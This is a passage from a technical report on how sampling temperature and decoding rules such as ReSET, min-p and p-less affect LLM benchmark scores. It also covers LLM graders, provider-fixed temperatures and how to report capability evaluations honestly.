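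It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from treating questions differently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule helped most at low and high starting temperatures and made little difference between 0.4 and 0.7. At low starting temperatures, it raised the temperature on at least 80 percent of questions. Adding 0.2 to the temperature for every question might have done nearly as well there, but Li and colleagues compared the rule only with temperatures that stayed fixed.

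Lowering the temperature when the vote is close can also do harm. In the seven-approach example, the correct answer leads by 51.5 to 48.5 percent at T = 0.8. With a vote this close, the rule would usually lower the temperature to T = 0.7, where the wrong answer leads by a wider margin, 55 to 45 percent.

Like majority voting itself, the rule doesn't suit programs or proofs. Some other methods that adapt to each question vary the number of draws instead of the temperature. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) does this, with the temperature fixed at 1.0 in its main tests.

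### Adjusting the temperature for each token

The appropriate amount of randomness varies widely between tokens in a single answer. When a model copies a number from one line to the next, only one digit is right at each step, but several ways to start a proof may work. In 2024, Zhang, Bao and Huang proposed EDT, which adjusts the temperature during generation according to entropy.

Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a controller by preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Identifying the better output in each pair requires an answer key, human judges or a reward model. The trained controller may need no labels for a new task, but it depends on the quality of those training signals and on whether what it learned from them applies to that task.

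*ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent entropy rule for reasoning models compressed to 4 bits per number. The paper reports that compression had two opposite effects. At tokens such as digits and operators, the right token usually remained the most probable, but wrong ones gained enough probability for the decoder to pick them occasionally. Where the reasoning could branch, in steps where the model was already uncertain, compression concentrated the probability on fewer options.

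Their first attempt used a fixed entropy threshold of about 0.6, with a low temperature for tokens below it and a high one for the rest. This goes wrong when the model is uncertain about a whole step, because the entropy of its digits rises too. ReSET therefore compares each token with its surroundings:

1. Split the working into steps wherever there is a blank line.
2. Estimate the average entropy of the current step. For the first 32 tokens of a step, use the average of the latest 32 tokens, including some from the previous step.
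3. If this estimate is no higher than the average for the answer so far, keep the fixed threshold. If it is higher, use the estimate itself as the threshold.
4. Draw tokens below the threshold at a low temperature, between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the model and task, and all others at T = 1.

Suppose the right digit has a probability of 80 percent at T = 1, and two wrong digits have 12 and 8 percent. The entropy is 0.64, just above the fixed threshold, so the simple rule would use T = 1 and pick a wrong digit 20 percent of the time. Sampling every token at the usual T = 0.6 would reduce that to 6 percent. If the average entropy of the step is 0.9 and the average for the answer is lower, ReSET treats the digit as relatively certain. At T = 0.2, the chance of a wrong digit is about 0.01 percent.

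Lee and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and averaged each score over eight runs. They used T = 0.6 for plain sampling.

| Benchmark | Uncompressed | Compressed, plain sampling | Compressed, ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 (contest mathematics) | 65.1% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.3% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.3% | 39.2% | 40.2% |

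ReSET recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to compression, although scores fell in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The fixed threshold averaged 60.9 percent on AIME, so on these figures most of the gain there came from comparing each token with its own step.

ReSET is only partly label-free. Its entropy threshold comes from the model's answers to five problems, without an answer key. But Lee and colleagues chose the low temperature separately for each model and task on a calibration set, presumably by accuracy, which requires labels.

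The AIME gain may also be too high. Lee and colleagues say the calibration set is separate from the test questions, but each model's main AIME score equals its best score in a sweep of four low temperatures on AIME itself. When every model used the same low temperature, the average score was between 61.2 and 61.6 percent. An evaluator without labels should therefore expect a gain of 1.3 to 1.7 points over plain sampling, not 2.6, and only 0.3 to 0.7 points over the fixed threshold.

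Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the higher temperature. With uncertain tokens at T = 0.6 and the others at T = 0.1, the AIME average was 59.7 percent, no better than plain sampling. Raising the uncertain tokens to T = 1 increased it to 61.6 percent. Making errors in the digits less likely may still matter, because it could allow a higher temperature elsewhere without more slips.

All of these are single-sample scores for compressed models. It is unclear whether the method would help majority voting or best-of-N, because it makes some tokens more varied and others less so. The method also requires control over the decoder at every token, which commercial services rarely offer.

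### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Truncation rules need no labels to run, although most have a number that someone has to set. For min-p, that number is a fraction of the top token's probability, so the cut-off rises when the model is confident. With a fraction of 0.1, two invented steps at T = 1 would look like this:

| Token | Uncertain step | After min-p | Confident step | After min-p |
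|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 43% | 85% | 100% |
| B | 35% | 36% | 8% | – |
| C | 14% | 14% | 4% | – |
| D | 7% | 7% | 2% | – |
| E | 2% | – | 1% | – |

The cut-off is 4.2 percent in the uncertain step, so token D survives at 7 percent. In the confident step it rises to 8.5 percent, which excludes token B at 8 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that this keeps answers accurate at high temperatures. They compared min-p with top-p using Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

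| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| T = 1 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| T = 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| T = 2 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p was clearly more accurate than top-p above T = 1, but the two were about equal at T = 0.7, and min-p's accuracy almost halved between T = 0.7 and T = 1.5. Its advantage on GPQA is harder to interpret. At T = 3, min-p scored 24.6 percent and top-p scored 0.5 percent, but guessing among the four options would score 25 percent on average.

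Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence for min-p and concluded that it doesn't improve on the usual rules. Their main test covered 9 models on GSM8K, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k, and also sampled with temperature alone. They then compared each rule's best score over the same number of settings, and min-p scored about the same as the others.

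Nguyen and colleagues replied that this run used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the run with the standard format and got nearly the same results, with min-p ahead for 2 of 12 models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found problems in the human ratings of stories. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. In the setting meant to produce varied stories, min-p was significantly better in five of their 12 comparisons, and in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In a separate test with an AI judge, min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p and ten times as much as temperature alone.

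Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that, in the same data, min-p came out ahead mainly under conditions where all the ratings were lower, so someone who wanted the best stories would choose other settings.

Much of the disagreement is about which comparison matters. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures because users commonly pick a particular one. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule's best results after tuning, which is a better way to judge peak performance, and the evidence on peak performance favours them. But picking the best of many settings requires an answer key. A rule that loses less at a badly chosen temperature has some value to an evaluator without one, even if its peak is no higher. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p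 may sometimes help at high temperatures.

That protection helps little at ordinary temperatures. When Lee and colleagues added min-p to their compressed reasoning models at T = 0.6, the AIME average fell from 59.9 percent to between 58.2 and 59.4 percent, depending on the min-p fraction.

The sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues scored single answers, so it doesn't settle whether min-p helps voting. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two rules under majority voting on GSM8K, with equal tuning (20 settings each). Min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety, but variety meant how much the correct answers differed from one another, which doesn't help a vote. The comparison also covers only Mistral 7B on one benchmark.

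### P-less sampling

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, removed the remaining number from the truncation rule. Their method computes a cut-off from the whole distribution, after applying the temperature:

$$L = \sum_v p(v)^2$$

P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least L, the chance that a randomly drawn token would match the "right" token if both came independently from the model's distribution. L is also the average probability of a drawn token. An average can't exceed the highest value, so p-less always keeps at least one token.

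In the uncertain step above, the threshold L is 32 percent at T = 1, so only A and B remain, at 55 and 45 percent after rescaling. At T = 2, their probabilities before rescaling fall to 32 and 29 percent, but L also falls, to 25 percent, so the same two tokens remain, now at 52 and 48 percent after rescaling. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would keep all five tokens at T = 2.

P-less can be strict enough to behave like greedy decoding. When only two tokens are possible, it always picks the likelier one unless they are exactly tied. With a split of 51 to 49 percent, the threshold L is 50.02 percent, so the second token is excluded. Raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer together, but the second token is still excluded.

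This could be a problem for reasoning models that loop. In the earlier example, a model has a 40 percent chance of rechecking its work and a 30 percent chance of taking each of two ways to move on. Here the cut-off L is 34 percent, so under p-less the model would recheck every time, as it does under greedy decoding. Real vocabularies contain many other tokens, which lower the cut-off as the temperature rises, so the model may be able to escape the loop at high temperatures.

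Tan and colleagues tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table averages its accuracy on GSM8K, CSQA (commonsense questions) and QASC (science questions). It leaves out GPQA, where no method beat random guessing.

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p (0.9) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 35.8% | 3.2% |
| Min-p (0.1) | 76.2% | 76.0% | 75.2% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
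| P-less | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

With p-less, the average changed by less than a point between T = 0.5 and T = 2. Its peak was no higher than the other rules' peaks, so its benefit is that the choice of temperature hardly matters for single answers. Tan and colleagues rank the methods by accuracy averaged between T = 0.5 and T = 2, which puts two thirds of the weight on temperatures above 1, where p-less has its largest advantage.

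The looping problem doesn't show up in these scores, but the questions are fairly easy, and reasoning models loop more on hard ones. A test on AIME problems that counted unfinished answers would be more informative.

P-less may keep accuracy steady partly by removing most of the randomness. With Mistral 7B at T = 1, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of greedy decoding on GSM8K and QASC, and 1.5 to 2.3 points higher on CSQA and GPQA. Tan and colleagues report that its text is about as varied as that of other methods at T = 1 and below, but they measured variety by counting repeated phrases, not by checking whether separate draws reach different answers. They also didn't test majority voting or pass@K. If most draws are nearly the same, extra draws will add little, and an evaluator drawing 100 answers could lose more from the lack of variety than from a poorly chosen temperature.

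## What evaluations and model providers fix, and what that does to capability claims

P-less sampling and the other alternatives to a tuned temperature require control over the decoder, which outside evaluators are losing. Most of the published methods described below use a default temperature or the one the developer recommends, and the providers of several leading models now allow no other setting.

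### Settings in published evaluations

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses T = 0 for ordinary models and T = 0.6 for reasoning models, unless a model's developer recommends another value. It ranks models on an index of nine benchmarks, with between one and five attempts at each question. It mostly reports the average success rate, which doesn't show how many questions a model could solve in five tries.

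One of the company's other benchmarks uses pass^5, which usually means the share of questions a model gets right in all five attempts. A question the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time counts for 33 percent under pass^5 and 99.97 percent under pass@5. The best temperature should therefore usually be lower for pass^5 than for pass@5.

Evaluators use different default temperatures even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software packages that run the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

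| Software | Default temperature |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 |

Most of them also word the question differently. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

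Benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Epoch AI measured 55 percent on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a claimed score of 65 percent. It attributes such gaps to different evaluation settings, but without those details it can't identify the exact cause. Gaps that large seem unusual. In a comparison of models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its results.

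These scores are all for single attempts. Meta's hacking tests, which use ten attempts per challenge at T = 1, are closer to what a risk assessment needs.

### A grader with no temperature set

Many evaluations grade answers with a second language model, which has its own temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Identical runs gave different verdicts on answers close to the pass mark, and for some of these answers the runs disagreed about 50 percent of the time.

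Setting the grader to T = 0, so that it always chose its most probable token, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers and found that one or two of seven borderline answers still got inconsistent verdicts. Borderline answers are the hardest case, so these figures don't show how often verdicts change over a whole test.

A few borderline answers can still decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose 87 of 100 answers clearly pass, six clearly fail, and each of the other seven has an independent 50 percent chance of passing. With a threshold of 90 percent, the same answers would pass the test in 77 percent of gradings.

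Averages and rankings are less sensitive to the grader's temperature than individual scores are. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but the average scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that two measures of inconsistency in a grader's comparisons barely changed between T = 0.1 and T = 0.9.

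*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) recommends running a grader several times and averaging its verdicts if they vary at T = 0. It also suggests that a changing verdict may mean only that the grader rates the two responses almost equally. More repeats won't settle such a case, but they will identify it so that a person can look at the answer. Tamba similarly wants evaluation tools to report, alongside the scores, how often the grader's verdict changes between repeats.

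### How providers removed the control

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 already had a fixed temperature. A forum thread, *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*, quotes documentation that fixed temperature, top-p and the number of answers per request at 1. The restriction spread to other providers in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Effect of requesting another temperature |
|---|---|
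| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | The API applies it |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported, and reasoning is always on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | Error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores it |

The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and *Using GPT-6*. Neither explains the change, and nor does Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The Anthropic guide recommends steering the model through the prompt, and adds that T = 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

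Google came closest to giving a reason for removing the temperature control. Before the removal, its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0, because Google had optimised the model's reasoning for that setting. The guide warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Pipis and colleagues found the same kind of looping in open reasoning models at low temperatures. This explains why Google might block temperatures below 1.0, but not why the newer models don't accept higher ones either.

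Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on July 21, 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the model's defaults as T = 1.0, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 64. The API currently accepts requests that include these settings but ignores the values. Google says later generations will return an error instead.

An API that ignores a temperature setting is worse for an evaluator than one that returns an error. Someone who tested Gemini 3.6 Flash at five temperatures from 0 to 1.5 would get five runs at T = 1.0, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. The same can happen with Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's own API rejects a custom temperature, but OpenRouter ignores it. An evaluation log could therefore show T = 0 for a run that used a different temperature.

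### What outside evaluators can still vary

An evaluator can still draw as many answers as the budget allows by repeating the request. Majority voting works as before, and so does best-of-N with unit tests, a proof checker or a separate reward model. Rewording the prompt can add variety that temperature no longer provides, as it did for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval.

The main setting that providers still offer is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, and Anthropic recommends retesting them after switching from an older model. The highest level isn't always best, because it can make the model overthink simple tasks. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists three levels, with the middle one as the default.

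Effort therefore raises much the same problem as temperature. The best level depends on the task, and choosing it by accuracy requires an answer key. Effort also interacts with the length limit, and Anthropic suggests allowing at least 64,000 tokens at the top two effort levels.

Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends using the thinking level or a required output format to make answers more predictable, but neither replaces temperature. A required format can prevent unusable answers, but it doesn't make two sampled answers agree in content. More reasoning may make them agree more often if it leads to the right answer, but it changes how the model solves the problem as well as how random its answers are.

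When a provider removes token probabilities, evaluators can't use another group of methods, which includes TURN, self-certainty and the entropy centroid. GPT-5.2 returns these probabilities only with reasoning off. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that reads, in part, "are not supported with reasoning models". ReSET, min-p and p-less are also unavailable, because they need control over the decoder.

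All of these methods still work on open-weight models, which anyone can run themselves. A laboratory can also use them on its unreleased models, because it controls the software that runs them. An outside evaluator could apply TURN to GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, but the result might not apply with reasoning on, which is the setting that matters most for testing the model's limits.

### Why a score is a poor upper bound

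Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find the most a model could do for someone misusing it, but a score shows only what the model did under one set of conditions. Solving a hacking challenge proves that the model can solve it, but a model that fails might still succeed with more attempts, better tools or another temperature.

A score of zero can be especially misleading. Suppose a model has a 0.3 percent chance of solving each of ten challenges on any attempt. With ten attempts at each, as in Meta's tests, it would score zero 74 percent of the time. Someone who made 1,000 attempts at one of those challenges, and could tell when one had worked, would solve it 95 percent of the time. If a better temperature doubled the success rate to 0.6 percent, the ten-attempt test would still give zero 55 percent of the time, so tuning the temperature wouldn't help much without many more attempts.

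The same applies to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 prompts to four models and found that refusals were less consistent at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which decisions flipped between runs rose from 5.1 percent at T = 0 to 23.6 percent at T = 1. The overall rate of compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 percent, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to count. A low average compliance rate can hide prompts that sometimes work. If a prompt has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, a person who retries it has a 64 percent chance of getting a harmful answer within 20 attempts.

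How much an untuned temperature understates capability depends on the default. In Du and colleagues' tests, T = 0.7 reduced performance only slightly on average, while T = 0.1 reduced it a great deal. The most serious mistake is probably reusing a near-zero temperature from a single-answer test for repeated attempts.

Other settings can affect results more than the choice between two reasonable temperatures. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, switching the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed results by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore choose a good scaffold and a realistic number of attempts before refining the temperature.

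The temperatures an evaluation should cover also depend on who can change the setting. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose any temperature, so a claim about the model's maximum capability has to cover temperatures that the developer doesn't recommend. Customers of a closed model with a fixed temperature are limited to the same setting as an outside evaluator, which makes the evaluator's test more realistic for misuse through the API. The developer still needs to test other temperatures to learn what someone could do with stolen weights.

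### How a shared temperature can reverse a ranking

The same temperature can mean different amounts of randomness in different models. Suppose again that extra training only multiplies a model's logits by 1.5, which turns model A into model B. B at T = 0.9 then behaves like A at T = 0.6, and B at T = 0.6 like A at T = 0.4. If A's voting accuracy is 58 percent at T = 0.4, 60 percent at its best temperature of 0.6 and 55 percent at 0.9, a comparison would come out like this:

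| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at T = 0.6 | 60% | 58% |
| Both at T = 0.9 | 55% | 60% |
| Each at its best temperature | 60% | 60% |

The two models are equally capable, but either can score higher depending on the evaluator's choice. Comparisons between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem.

Artificial Analysis lists identical conditions, including consistent temperature settings, among its principles. In practice, it follows developers' recommendations, so the temperature can differ between models. This is probably fairer than using one value for all of them. But a recommended temperature may suit single answers better than voting or repeated attempts, which is why Meta overrode the recommendation for Llama 4 Maverick in its hacking tests.

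### The case for defaults

The strongest reason to evaluate at the default temperature is that most users never change it, and users of the newest closed models can't. A score at the default therefore describes everyday performance more accurately than one at a tuned temperature, even if the tuned score is higher.

Defaults also make results easier to reproduce and compare. Epoch similarly says that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing the limits of their abilities requires the leading products. Adapting the set-up to each model makes direct comparisons difficult and risks raising the score on one test without improving anything else.

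A developer's recommendation may also reflect information that outsiders lack. Google presumably had test results behind its advice to keep Gemini 3 at T = 1.0. An evaluator who used T = 0 for repeatability might have measured how often the model gets stuck in loops instead of how capable it is.

Fixing the temperature at a default in advance also keeps an evaluator from tuning it on the test answers, which is one way to raise the score by luck.

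### How picking the best temperature inflates a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and temperature makes no difference to the model. It always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 50 percent chance on each of the other 20. Its true accuracy is 70 percent. If an evaluator tries several temperatures and reports the highest score, the average result will be:

| Temperatures tried | One run at each | Average of 16 runs at each |
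|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 70.9% |

With ten temperatures and one run at each, the evaluator adds 3.4 points by luck alone. That could easily put the model ahead of an equally good one that was run only once. Averaging 16 runs, as Epoch does for most models on GPQA Diamond, removes most of the inflation. In Epoch's test of gpt-oss, reporting only the best combination of prompt and temperature would have given a score of 80 percent, with no good evidence that this combination was better than the others.

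The problem is much worse on small tests. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 12 hacking challenges within ten attempts, whatever the temperature. An evaluator who runs the test at five temperatures and reports the best pass@10 will get 67 percent on average.

That figure overstates what the model can do in ten attempts, but understates what it achieved in the whole evaluation. The evaluator made 50 attempts at each challenge, and on average the model will have solved 97 percent of the challenges at least once. Those successes are real if the checker is reliable. An accurate report would present them as the result of 50 attempts spread over five temperatures, rather than present the best of the five results as if it were the only one.

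To estimate performance at a tuned temperature, an evaluator can split the questions in half, choose the temperature on one half, and score the model at that temperature on the other. They then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every question counts towards the result, but none influences the temperature at which it is scored. This method still requires an answer key and enough questions to tune on.

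### A procedure without an answer key

An evaluator who can't tune on labelled data can still make a defensible choice by settling the method before seeing any scores:

1. **Name the claim.** It might be that users get correct answers 70 percent of the time, that one model is better than another, or that nobody could complete a certain attack with 100 attempts. Each of these needs a different test.
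2. **Fix the number of attempts and the selector.** Both should match the claim. A claim about an attacker with 100 attempts and a working checker requires pass@100, while a claim about a user who sees one answer requires single-sample accuracy.
3. **Check that the settings work.** Ask the model 50 times for a random word at the lowest and the highest temperature. If the answers are equally varied, the provider may be ignoring the setting.
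4. **Choose the temperature by a written rule.** The rule should depend only on information available before scoring.
5. **Run a sweep and report all of it.** The main result stays at the chosen temperature, even if another one scores higher.

The rule in step 4 depends on what the evaluator can control. If the provider fixes the temperature, the evaluator can apply the same procedure to reasoning effort instead. For an open-weight model, a good option is a temperature tuned on a similar labelled benchmark with the same number of attempts. If no similar benchmark exists, TURN is a reasonable choice for ordinary models. For reasoning models, the developer's recommended temperature seems safer because nobody appears to have tested TURN on them.

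The sweep in step 5 doesn't require knowing the right answers. With majority voting, the evaluator can count how many questions get a different winning answer when the temperature changes. A low count means the choice of temperature hardly affects accuracy. If the winner is the same at T = 0.6 and T = 1.0 on 94 of 100 questions, the accuracy at those temperatures can differ by at most six points, whatever the correct answers are. The count can't show which temperature is better. Some winners will also change by chance, so it helps to repeat the vote at one temperature and see how many change then.

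The evaluator can also report, for each temperature, how many answers looped, hit the length limit or had no usable final answer. A sharp rise in any of these is a good reason to distrust the score.

Where success can be checked, the sweep should compare temperatures question by question. Suppose two temperatures give different results on ten of 200 questions, and the higher temperature is right on eight of those ten. It leads by three percentage points, but if the two temperatures were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen 11 percent of the time.

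For example, an evaluator might test an open-weight model on 12 hacking challenges to find out what an attacker could do with 100 attempts at each. They decide beforehand to use the recommended temperature of 1.0 and also test at 0.7 and 1.3. The model solves five challenges at 1.0, four at 0.7 and five at 1.3. Across all three temperatures, it solves six different challenges.

The main result is five out of 12, or 42 percent. If the challenges are a random sample of similar ones, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 68 percent, so the uncertainty from so few challenges is much larger than the differences between temperatures. The evaluator should report the six challenges separately, as the result of 300 attempts at three temperatures, because that number is more informative for a claim about the most the model can do.

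The report should also give the exact model version, the provider, the truncation rule, the reasoning effort, the length limit and the scaffold. If a language model did the grading, the report should include its temperature and how often its grades change when it regrades the same answer. If the provider doesn't disclose a setting or let the evaluator choose it, the evaluator can record that, so that readers don't mistake a missing value for T = 0.
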